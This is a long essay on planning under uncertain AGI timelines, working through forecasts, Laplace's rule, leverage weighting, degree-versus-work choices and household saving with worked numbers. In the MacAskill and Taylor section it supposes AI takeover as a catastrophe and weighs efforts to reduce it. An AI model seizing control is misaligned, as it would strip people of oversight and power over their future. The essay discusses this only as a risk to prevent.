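The medians in the table span about 23 years, partly because they refer to different milestones. An AI that can replace programmers may be far from replacing everyone. The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and its respondents' timelines had shortened by about 30 per cent in the year before it.

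Question wording can make an even larger difference. In the older survey that Yudkowsky quoted in 2017, two nearly equivalent questions drew answers of 44 and 121 years, a gap more than three times the span of the whole table. Those figures are out of date, but they suggest that many experts had no settled view before they were asked. If so, their answers are weak evidence for any particular date, including a late one.

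### Learning from people who disagree

Ord's main argument for a wide spread is based on disagreement among well-informed people. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that any well-informed person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly. Ord points out that, among equals, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence. Most of them have wide spreads themselves. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI gathered in 2023, every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide.

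He suggests that people could do a lot worse than average the experts' distributions. The average gives each date the probability

p(t) = w₁ × p₁(t) + w₂ × p₂(t) + …

where p₁ and p₂ are the forecasters' distributions and the weights w, which add up to one, reflect how far the person trusts each forecaster. Suppose that one forecaster gives AGI within three years a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 5. If the researcher trusts them equally, her credence is 27.5 per cent and she should hedge. If she trusts the second four times as much as the first, it is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 per cent, and she should carry on. Her choice therefore depends on whether the forecasters really are equals.

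Some recent evidence suggests they aren't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

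The researcher can use Bayes' theorem to work out how such a record should affect the weights. She multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that the forecaster had given to what then happened, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Kokotajlo had given a chance of about 4 per cent to the acceleration that METR reported. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster had given it 1 per cent. If the researcher had trusted the sceptic four times as much as Kokotajlo, she should now trust them equally. With the two forecasts in the example, that would raise her credence from 14 per cent to 27.5 per cent and change her decision.

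But a good record on 18 months of progress doesn't prove that someone can date AGI, and other evidence favours the sceptics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. AI at these companies manages much shorter tasks than METR's tests or the *AI 2027* scenario would imply, and the gap widened between June and October. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's November report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

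Even the same forecasters can reach very different conclusions within a few months. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, using a different measure, they found that AI was five months ahead of that forecast.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* was cited earlier as an argument against single numbers, also objects that stated probabilities hide the models behind them and that people copy them from one another. If ten people all took their figure from the same person, averaging the ten counts one opinion ten times.

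The AI Futures Project at least publishes its models. Its simplest one, from August, estimates how many times faster AI makes programmers work. Kokotajlo puts this speedup at 2 today and thinks an automated coder would correspond to 20. He assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Anyone who doubts the result can see which input to question. If AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in an earlier study, the date moves to May 2029.

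The published inputs also support Benson-Tilsen's worry about imitation. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would have given a forecast of November 2027. He lengthened it to five months partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters. One critic of Ord's essay tries to limit this problem by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe if they ignored other people's forecasts. More forecasters could do the same, or publish their probabilities both with and without that influence.

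### An estimate without a model

Someone who trusts none of the forecasters can still get a figure from how long people have been trying. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events whose chance is unknown. It treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, and starts by regarding every value of that chance, from zero to one, as equally likely. After n trials without a success, the probability of at least one success in the next m is

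P = m / (n + m + 1)

The formula comes from comparing two runs of failures. Averaged over every possible value of the chance, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m trials all fail, given n failures so far, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting this from one gives P.

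People usually date AI research from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI arriving in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. The chance for the next three years is 3/74, or about 4 per cent, so the researcher should carry on with her book.

The result depends on when we start counting trials. Starting in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on thinking machines, barely changes it. But someone might argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. In that case there have been 14 failures, and the chance of success in the next decade is 10/25, or 40 per cent.

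Changing the length of each trial makes little difference after so many years. The chance for the next decade is 12.5 per cent with monthly trials instead of yearly ones, and 11 per cent with ten-year trials. The length matters a great deal at the start. Laplace's rule gave AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year after Dartmouth with yearly trials, or in the first month with monthly trials, and neither is believable. If the researcher instead starts from a 1 per cent chance in the first year, the formula becomes m/(n + m + 99). The chance for the next decade is then 6 per cent counting from 1956 and 8 per cent counting from 2012, so the choice of starting year matters much less.

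She could also count trials by the amount of research rather than by time. The field is far larger than it was in 1956. If the next ten years will contain as much AI research as the past 70, then m equals n, and the chance is about 50 per cent. So a person with no model of AI still has to choose what to count, and a reasonable choice could put her on either side of a threshold.

Laplace's rule also ignores everything except the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. If someone has watched a building site for 70 days without seeing a finished house, the rule gives a 12 per cent chance that the house will be finished in the next ten days. They should abandon that figure if the roof is already on. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as evidence of this kind. AI is speeding up AI research more than he had expected, and its contribution is also growing faster, so he thinks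 full automation of that research is closer than he had believed.

To move from a chance of 3/74 to her 20 per cent threshold, the researcher would need evidence about six times as likely to appear if AGI is less than three years away as if it isn't. The first chance means odds of 3 to 71, and the second means odds of 1 to 4. METR's report might be that strong, but someone who expects the acceleration to stall could reasonably think it weaker.

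### Acting on the whole spread

Ord first warns against picking a convenient date from the credible range, as the mayor in his volcano story does. In July he extended the story so that some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks. Ord also rejects waiting until the timing is less uncertain, for reasons much like Yudkowsky's.

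Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving early, and to give that possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects people already working on AI safety may have gone too far in that direction. One reader disagreed, arguing that, outside research on controlling AI, almost no one studies how the problems AI will cause could be solved if it came soon.

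Planning for late arrival also means planning for a different world. Ord notes that by 2035 America will be in the presidential term after next, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, and China will have had 13 years since the first export controls to build its own chip industry. Plans that depend on who holds power now will be less useful, and ideas that seem politically hopeless today may be possible. He advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in charge, and to avoid claims that will discredit them if AI is slow to arrive. He also suggests spending less time on the daily AI news.

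In the interview, Ord recommended that people specialise rather than each prepare for every date, so that the whole community covers the plausible dates while each person does what suits them. A person might therefore keep their career unchanged and still take the whole spread seriously, if enough others are preparing for early arrival. This defence depends on what others are doing, and it gets weaker as more people use it, because no department will prepare for AGI in three years if every department head assumes that another department is doing so.

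### A book that takes five years

Many worthwhile projects are slow, such as founding an organisation, completing a PhD or building a field of research. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. He is glad he wrote it, and many people working on those threats tell him the book inspired them. He also helped found Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord's examples are successes chosen with hindsight, and most books and organisations achieve far less, but they show how much a person could give up by ruling out every slow project.

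For a while afterwards, Ord thought there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that it would take five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, publish it and let its ideas spread. A one in five chance of being too late would still leave 80 per cent of the book's expected value. The book is therefore the better choice if publishing it in time would be worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the best quick alternative, leaving aside any extra value in acting early. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

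The figure of 80 per cent slightly overstates how much of its value the book keeps, because it assumes the whole benefit arrives in year five. Suppose that half arrives then and half in 2038, by which time Ord thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI will have arrived. The book then keeps 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65 per cent, of its value. Ord's conclusion still holds if the book is much better than the alternative. Someone who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of disrupting everything before 2028, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, should expect a new book to keep at most half its value.

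The commenter who wants most people to concentrate on early arrival is also the critic who publishes independent figures. They give a 50 per cent chance that AI fully automates its own research within five years. They also think that effort has more leverage if AGI comes early, and that work aimed at early dates carries over to late ones better than the reverse.

To see how much this last claim matters, suppose that a slow project is worth 10 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. Work aimed at early dates is worth 10 if AI comes early and some fraction c of 10 if it comes late. With a chance p of early arrival, the slow project is better when

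(1 − p) × (1 − c) > p

With Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the slow project is better unless the early work keeps at least three-quarters of its value if AI arrives late. With a 50 per cent chance, the slow project is never better, even if late arrival would make the early work worthless.

How useful work done in case AI arrives soon will be if AI arrives later depends on the kind of work. If a researcher writes an article telling the present government how to license AI models, it will probably be out of date by 2035. What she learns about AI and the people she meets while writing it may still be useful. Ord could accept that and still object to everyone writing such articles, because someone has to start the projects that will be ready by then.

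## Studying first or working now

A student who wants to reduce the risks from AI also has to choose between taking a junior job now and studying for some years so that she can do better work later. If she studies and AGI arrives before she graduates, she may have missed her chance to help. If she takes the job and AGI arrives in 2045, she may have lost far more by skipping her studies than she gained by starting early.

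One first-year university student has published a calculation for this choice, with figures that are admittedly made up. In the "sprint", a person teaches herself machine learning full-time and joins safety research as soon as she can. She achieves 5 units of good on short timelines, because she starts behind more experienced people, and 2 on medium timelines, because she has used up her savings without learning the foundations. If she stays at university instead, she achieves nothing on short timelines and 50 on medium ones. With the two equally likely, the expected values are

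EV(sprint) = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

EV(study) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Compared with studying first, working now gains 5 if AGI comes early and loses 48 if it comes late, so it is the better choice only if the probability of early AGI is above 48/(48 + 5), or about 91 per cent. Hardly anyone is that confident that AGI will come early, so nearly everyone should study first.

This result depends almost entirely on valuing study at 50 on medium timelines, which makes the graduate 25 times as useful as the sprinter in the same future. If studying were worth 10, the threshold would fall to 62 per cent. If it only doubled what she could do, from 2 to 4, the threshold would be 29 per cent, and serious forecasts for the next few years fall both above and below that figure.

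The calculation also assumes that someone who sprints never studies later. Suppose she could enrol after three years if AGI had not arrived, and would still achieve 45 of the 50 units. Sprinting would then gain 5 units if AGI arrives within three years and lose 5 if it doesn't, so she should sprint if early arrival is more likely than not. The threshold drops from 91 to 50 per cent because she can postpone the degree but not the work that matters only in the next three years.

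### What a degree is worth

People who have started PhDs disagree about how much they help. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the usual alternatives are much worse at training people to lead research, but grants that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in the field. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, someone who quit a PhD in Germany lists reasons against doing one. Part of the disagreement depends on which job the student wants afterwards.

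In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023), then a careers adviser, worked out roughly how much better a degree must make someone's work to justify the delay. He used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 41 per cent chance that AGI would arrive more than about six years later, and a 9 per cent chance that AGI, by that question's definition, had already arrived. Setting aside the 9 per cent left a chance of 41/91, or 45 per cent, that a career delayed by six years would still begin before AGI. If work after AGI is worthless, the delay is worthwhile when the degree makes a person's work at least about 2.2 times as valuable.

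Lawsen thinks the true requirement is lower, because PhD students already do research and some careers are nearly closed to people without the degree. He advises students to think less about timelines and more about whether a particular PhD suits them, including how much guidance and support the supervisor gives.

Tristan Cook objected in a comment that shorter timelines should mean a PhD has to be a better fit to be worth doing, and Lawsen's own method implies this. If the chance of a career after the PhD fell from 45 to 25 per cent, the degree would have to make a person's work four times as valuable. Someone whose work would become ten times as valuable should still enrol, but someone whose work would become only three times as valuable should now go straight to work. Timelines therefore matter most to students for whom the degree is only moderately useful.

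Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objected instead that Lawsen counted a year of work as equally valuable whenever it came before AGI. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40 per cent a year and would still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year when the danger arrived. Doing a year of community-building one year sooner would therefore make it 10 to 20 per cent more valuable. He estimated that a year of work now was worth three to ten times as much as a year of work ten years later. Growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over a decade, so the top of his range requires faster growth or some other advantage to starting early. One advantage he mentions is that some research can't begin until other research is finished, so ten people working for ten years can achieve much more than 100 people working for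 one.

Lawsen replied that he had also left out considerations on the other side. People working just before AGI will better understand what they are dealing with, and experienced researchers become more useful as newcomers arrive and need guidance. A PhD mostly replaces the junior years of a career, which are the least productive.

### Weighting dates by leverage

Todd suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, people might do best to divide their effort among them 70:15:15. That split gives each date a decision weight w(t), based on both its probability p(t) and the leverage L(t) that effort has there:

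w(t) = p(t) × L(t) / (sum over all dates s of p(s) × L(s))

Each date's weight is its probability times its leverage, p(t) × L(t), divided by the sum of these products over all dates. Equal credences in three timelines give weights of 70:15:15 only if effort does about 4.7 times as much good on the short timeline as on either of the others. Even an unlikely date can get a large weight. If early arrival has a 20 per cent chance and three times the leverage of late arrival, its weight is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43 per cent.

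Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect work to have more leverage if AI comes early. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take ten researcher-years, a thousand or a hundred thousand. If a person spreads their credence evenly over these orders of magnitude, every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. If AI comes late, r will be much larger, because more people will have had more time to work on the problem.

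Cotton-Barratt compares AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 (S, for soon) with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L, for later). An extra unit of work on each is worth v, and

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here n is how relevant today's work will be. It tends to be higher for AI that comes soon, because people can see more clearly what they will need. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it came early, and that the problem would receive 10 times as much work in total if it came late. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on AI that comes soon was worth about three times as much as extra work on AI that comes later, even though AI was much more likely to come later.

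The assumption about returns also shows how a whole community might divide its effort. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to spend today and gives early arrival a 20 per cent chance. If AI comes late, people will do R further units of work on it in the meantime, whatever the community does now. The best amount x to spend on early arrival makes the last unit equally useful on both sides:

0.2/x = 0.8/(100 − x + R)

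which gives x = 0.2 × (100 + R). If nobody will do any further work, R is zero and early arrival should get 20 units, in line with its probability. If R is 100, it should get 40. If R is 400, it should get all 100, because the future will take care of late arrival and only the present can prepare for early arrival.

But today's work may also attract later workers. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that effort on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done, so a 1 per cent boost now is still a 1 per cent boost decades later. An extra unit of work therefore gives a larger percentage boost to the problem with less past work. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. He expects the truth to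 lie between the two models, and concludes that work on late arrival should aim largely at bringing in more people.

The inputs are far less certain than the choice of model. The least favourable answers to the three questions in the first model reduce the 3.3 to 0.12, and the most favourable raise it to 153. The estimates are eleven years old, and the "soon" period now has only nine years left. Someone who thinks the two periods equally likely and keeps the other medians gets 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both favour early arrival. But much of the safety research since 2015 has been about systems like today's. If three times as much work has now gone into early arrival as into late arrival, the second model gives only a third.

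### The case against always leaning early

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether early dates offer more leverage. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each world is, so their note is entirely about L(t).

They accept that early dates for AI's arrival are more neglected and carry a greater risk of AI takeover, but point out that people have longer to prepare for later ones. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued, it would have two to six times its 2027 resources by 2035, and about six to 56 times by 2045. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and would probably have longer to use human-level AI workers before AI far surpassed human level.

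If Cotton-Barratt is right about diminishing returns, growth in resources raises leverage less than these multiples imply. If a community's resources and its field both grow sixfold, the community changes the chance of success by about as much as before. It gains leverage only if its resources grow faster than everyone else's effort, and according to Forethought's note, governments and other funders would probably spend much more on the problem if they had longer to notice it.

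MacAskill and Taylor's less familiar point concerns what is at stake. A person who reduces the risk of takeover by one percentage point has done more good if the future without a takeover would go well than if a small clique would seize power anyway. They therefore separate two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

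For the first kind, they estimate how good the future would be for each date. Each author multiplies the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, leaving good enough values in charge, and then avoiding serious mistakes in acting on those values. Taylor gets 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill gets 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both think 2027 is worse than 2035 mainly because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 because China, or another authoritarian state, is more likely to be in the lead by then.

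(Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. That narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but leaves 2035 ahead.)

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027. A researcher who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there, supposing she thinks the two equally likely. The authors think some people could. Their conclusions vary with the kind of work:

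| Kind of work | Where leverage is probably highest |
|---|---|
| Direct work against AI takeover, by well-informed people who can start now | The early part of a 2–10 year range |
| Funding work against AI takeover | The later part of that range, around 2035 |
| Improving the future if there is no takeover | More than 10 years away, for example 2045 |

Funders have less leverage in 2027 because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars at such short notice. The recommendation about improving the future is tentative. The main reason for it is that takeover is less likely if AI comes late, so the improvements are more likely to last.

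The authors don't put much trust in their numbers. They say that on a different day, or with a slightly different model, they could easily have estimated that the future was most valuable on the 2027 timeline. Their distinction between types of work is more reliable because it doesn't need exact figures. A first-year student is not yet one of the well-informed people in the top row. She might become one by taking a job, but by the end of 2026 the 2027 date was only about a year away, and she would spend part of that year learning.

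### Levin's master's degree

In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin (2026) applies leverage weighting to the decision whether to take a degree. He imagines someone who could study for a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

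He first assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033. She would then work for seven years if she took the job, or for five years at 1.4 times the effect if she took the degree, so the two options tie at seven years' worth of work. When he replaces the single date with a spread of arrival dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Levin then stops treating AI's arrival as a deadline. He thinks people will make the most important decisions about AI in the years before and after the main milestones, and have probably made some already, so a plan should follow the dates of those decisions. He takes his distribution of "decision importance" from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt and multiplies each period by his own estimate of leverage. The result is what he calls a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage":

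| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Before he adds leverage, studying first is worth more than starting work now. A student who starts work now contributes in all three periods up to 2036, which are worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. One who studies first misses the first period's 15 but gets 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage, starting now is worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while studying first is still worth 63. What happens after 2036 is the same either way, so the multiplier of 1/3 doesn't affect this choice.

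Levin says his multipliers may well be totally wrong. He adapted them from the answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey within Coefficient Giving, the funder whose blog he was writing on. But a multiplier much lower than 3 would be enough to change the student's decision. By studying, she gives up 15 × L, where L is the leverage of work before 2029, and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18. She should therefore start work if L is above 18/15 = 1.2.

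The size of the degree's benefit matters just as much. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worthwhile. The first-year student assumes that studying makes her 25 times as useful, so most of the disagreement between the two calculations is about education rather than AI. If she could do half her usual useful work while studying, as some research students can, she would lose only 7.5 × L by studying, and the multiplier at which she should start work would rise to 2.4.

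Levin's 15 per cent for the share of decision importance before 2029 may also be too low, given Greenblatt's own view of AI progress. In April 2026, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. Levin's post came two months later, so its figure may already allow for this. But METR's report on Anthropic came after the post, and anyone who moved their forecasts forward because of that report should probably move some decision importance forward too. If 30 per cent of decision importance fell before 2029 and 40 per cent in the next eight years, the degree would lose 30 and gain 16, even with no extra leverage at early dates.

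Levin points out that a degree has an advantage over other slow projects because it remains useful in many futures, whereas researchers preparing for AGI in the 2040s have to guess what the technology and politics will be like then. He has still applied the argument for working now to himself, and says he probably won't return to his own master's after a four-year leave of absence.

### Delaney's 30th percentile

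In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney suggests a simpler way to allow for leverage. He thinks the reasons for concentrating on early dates are slightly stronger than those for late ones. He proposes that people working on AI safety should perhaps plan for the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived.

Many of his reasons are the familiar ones about neglect and predictability. He also argues that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because a person who learns that AGI is far off has time to change course. On the other side, many people in the field are young and will be more influential later, and international agreements may need steps that nobody can rush. He also mentions that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety rules, which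 would make political work more promising if AGI comes under a later government.

This tilt is milder than Levin's. Assuming an even spread within each period, half of the weight in Levin's adjusted distribution falls before about the start of 2030. About 22 per cent of the unadjusted decision importance falls before that date, so Levin is in effect planning around the 22nd percentile.

The student also needs to choose a forecast. On Ord's forecast for transformative AI, the 30th percentile falls in the 2030s, some years after she would finish the master's. According to Levin, Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. Greenblatt's 30th percentile therefore falls around the time she would graduate, leaving her almost no time to benefit from the degree.

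Delaney admits that a single date is a simplification and that people should in theory weigh an act's effects over all dates. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* comes closer to this. It advises students to write the best plan they can for AGI in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, and to estimate how much good each plan would do if AGI arrived in that year. They then multiply each estimate by their credence in that year and choose the plan with the highest result (the "argmax").

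The method can still miss the best plan, because it scores each one only at the date it was made for. Suppose a student's credences in the three dates are 20, 40 and 40 per cent, and her three plans are worth 10, 6 and 7 at their own dates. The scores are 2, 2.4 and 2.8, so she picks the plan for 2042. But if the plan for 2032 would still be worth 5 in 2042, and the plan for 2042 would be worthless in 2032, the plan for 2032 scores 4.4 over both dates and the plan for 2042 scores 2.8. The post allows for this by advising cautious students to blend their plans.

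### Beliefs and decision weights

A decision weight can differ widely from a credence, though the two are easy to confuse because both are percentages spread over dates. Levin's figures for the period before 2029 show the difference. Greenblatt gives fully automated AI research a little under a 30 per cent chance by then, he puts the period's share of decision importance at 15 per cent, and Levin's weighted share is 44 per cent. Only the first figure is a belief about when AI will reach some level of ability.

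A student who tells her friends that there is a 44 per cent chance of AGI before 2029 because she read Levin's post has mistaken a judgment about where effort is useful for a forecast. Her work may do three times as much good if AGI comes early, but that doesn't make early AGI any more likely. If her friends adjust their timelines to match hers, the mistake spreads. It can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with AI safety, such as how she plans to repay her student loan.

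In a comment under Lawsen's post, Todd says that people should "act as if" timelines are shorter than they are. This can be good advice about how to divide effort, but someone who acts on a belief for long enough may come to hold it. A reader commenting on the argmax post describes a person who would have eight times as much impact if timelines are long but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. The arithmetic slightly favours planning for long timelines, but the reader worries that doing so while believing short ones are more likely would be uncomfortable enough to make the work worse. The post itself warns students not to change their credences to justify a plan they already prefer.

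She can also go wrong by counting leverage twice. In the expected value rule, the payoff u(a,t) depends on how much useful work she does, q(a,t), and how much good each unit of it does, which is leverage:

u(a,t) = L(t) × q(a,t)

She can therefore multiply credences by u, or decision weights by q, and both methods will rank her options in the same order. Multiplying decision weights by u would count leverage twice, because u already includes it. The researcher's payoffs in the earlier table are values of u, so she should multiply them by her credences alone.

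In the first-year student's calculation, the 5 units for sprinting on short timelines are also meant to include all the good the work does. If she read Levin and tripled the early payoff, the gain from sprinting would rise to 15 and the threshold would fall from 91 to 76 per cent, even though she had learned nothing about AI or her own abilities. She can check for this by asking whether she would have chosen a number below 5 if ten times as many people were working on the problem. If so, the 5 already accounts for neglect, and tripling it would count neglect twice.

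A reader can make both mistakes at once. Someone who mistook Levin's 44 per cent for an unweighted figure and applied his multipliers again to his final column would get about 73 per cent for the period before 2029. Applying them a third time would give about 90 per cent, and each repetition would make the degree look worse.

### When people with the same credences should differ

Delaney thinks people who agree completely about timelines should still specialise in different ones, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early dates and school pupils on later ones. Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, similarly contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official.

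Suppose a student and an official both give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, and both are considering a full-time degree:

| Person and choice | AGI comes early | AGI comes late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student starts work | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Student takes the degree | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Official stays in post | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Official takes the degree | 0 | 12 | 9 |

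The student should study and the official should stay in his job. The student's threshold for working now is 80 per cent, because she could do little in the next three years and has much to learn. The official's is about 17 per cent, because he already has influence and the degree would increase it by only a fifth. Their best choices differ even though they agree on the facts about AI.

The student's figures could change quickly. Todd says in the interview that people without a background in AI can get into communications, policy and government roles within a couple of months. If she found such a job and could achieve 15 units in it before an early AGI, her threshold would fall to 4/(4 + 15), or 21 per cent, and she should take the job instead. She might therefore learn more about what to do by applying for jobs than by reading forecasts for another month.

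Two students with the same credences and skills might also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Delaney observes that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually short timelines, which is a reason to focus on them. But if catastrophe is very likely, the best hope may be that AGI comes late, which favors focusing on late dates. Both arguments make sense if extra effort matters most when the outcome could go either way. In a common model, the chance P of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, so a little more effort raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P).

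An optimist might put P at 70 per cent if AGI comes early and 98 per cent if it comes late. Her leverage is then proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the early case and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, in the late case, so her effort does over ten times as much good if AGI comes early. A pessimist might put P at 2 per cent in the early case and 40 per cent in the late case, which gives about 0.02 and 0.24, so her effort does about twelve times as much good if AGI comes late. The optimist therefore has more reason to start work now, while the pessimist, though more frightened, has more reason to take the degree.

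Two students who agree about all of this may still do best to choose differently. If early work has diminishing returns, the first person to fill an urgent vacancy does more good than the tenth, and at some point another student would do better to train for later. Cook wanted the community to estimate how many people should be doing PhDs, while Lawsen doubted that such central planning is a sensible way to allocate talent. Without a plan, a student can at least ask an employer how many good applicants it turned away last year. If the employer rejected fifty people as capable as she is, she would add little to what it achieves before 2029 by taking the job, however much leverage those years offer. If it left the post empty, she has a much stronger reason to postpone the degree.

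## How much a household should save

For most choices about books and degrees, a higher chance of early AGI was a reason to work faster. The effect on saving is less clear, because a household that becomes convinced AGI is near may have good reason to save much more or much less.

If AGI kills everyone, money saved for later is wasted. If it makes the economy grow very fast and everyone shares the gains, people will be richer later and have less reason to save now. But if AGI replaces workers, their savings may be all they have to live on. And if owners of capital earn very high returns, a small sum saved today could become a large one.

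### The same date and opposite plans

Suppose the housing researcher's life has two periods. She earns 100 now and expects to earn 60 later, when she will work less. For simplicity, savings earn no interest, and she cares equally about her satisfaction in both periods. Her satisfaction from spending an amount c is ln c, so a 10 per cent rise in spending adds the same satisfaction whether she is rich or poor. Without AGI, she should save 20 now so that she can spend 80 in each period.

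Now suppose AGI may arrive between the two periods. How much she should save depends on what it does:

| What AGI does | Best saving if AGI is certain | Best saving if AGI is 20 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 0 | 11 |
| Triples her later earnings | Borrow 40 | 15 |
| Ends her earnings | 50 | 32 |
| Kills everyone (three chances in four) or ends her earnings (one in four) | 20 | 20 |

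So even a completely reliable report that AGI was coming would not tell her whether to save more or less. In the last row, the two effects cancel. If d is the chance that AGI kills her and l the chance that it ends her earnings, saving an amount s is worth

EV(s) = ln(100 − s) + (1 − d − l) × ln(60 + s) + l × ln(s)

When she saves 20, saving the last unit reduces her satisfaction now by 1/80. Later, that unit is worth 1/80 if nothing has changed, four times as much (1/20) if she has lost her earnings and is living on 20 instead of 80, and nothing if she is dead. Compared with no change, losing her earnings raises the unit's value by 3/80 and death lowers it by 1/80. The loss now therefore equals the expected benefit later when d = 3l, meaning she is three times as likely to die as to lose her earnings.

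If death is three times as likely as lost earnings, she should save 20 whether the chance of AGI is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. She can therefore keep her savings plan without knowing anything about when AGI will arrive, but she needs a fairly definite view of what it would do. If she thought the two outcomes were equally likely, she should save 25 with a 20 per cent chance of AGI and 33 with a 100 per cent chance.

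High returns complicate this. Suppose AGI also multiplies savings by ten. If the researcher still has her earnings, saving becomes much more attractive. If she has lost them, saving is no more attractive than it would be without the high returns, because each unit saved buys ten times as much but she is also ten times as rich, so each purchase matters a tenth as much to her. In that case, someone more averse to hardship would save less, since a small sum would be enough to live on.

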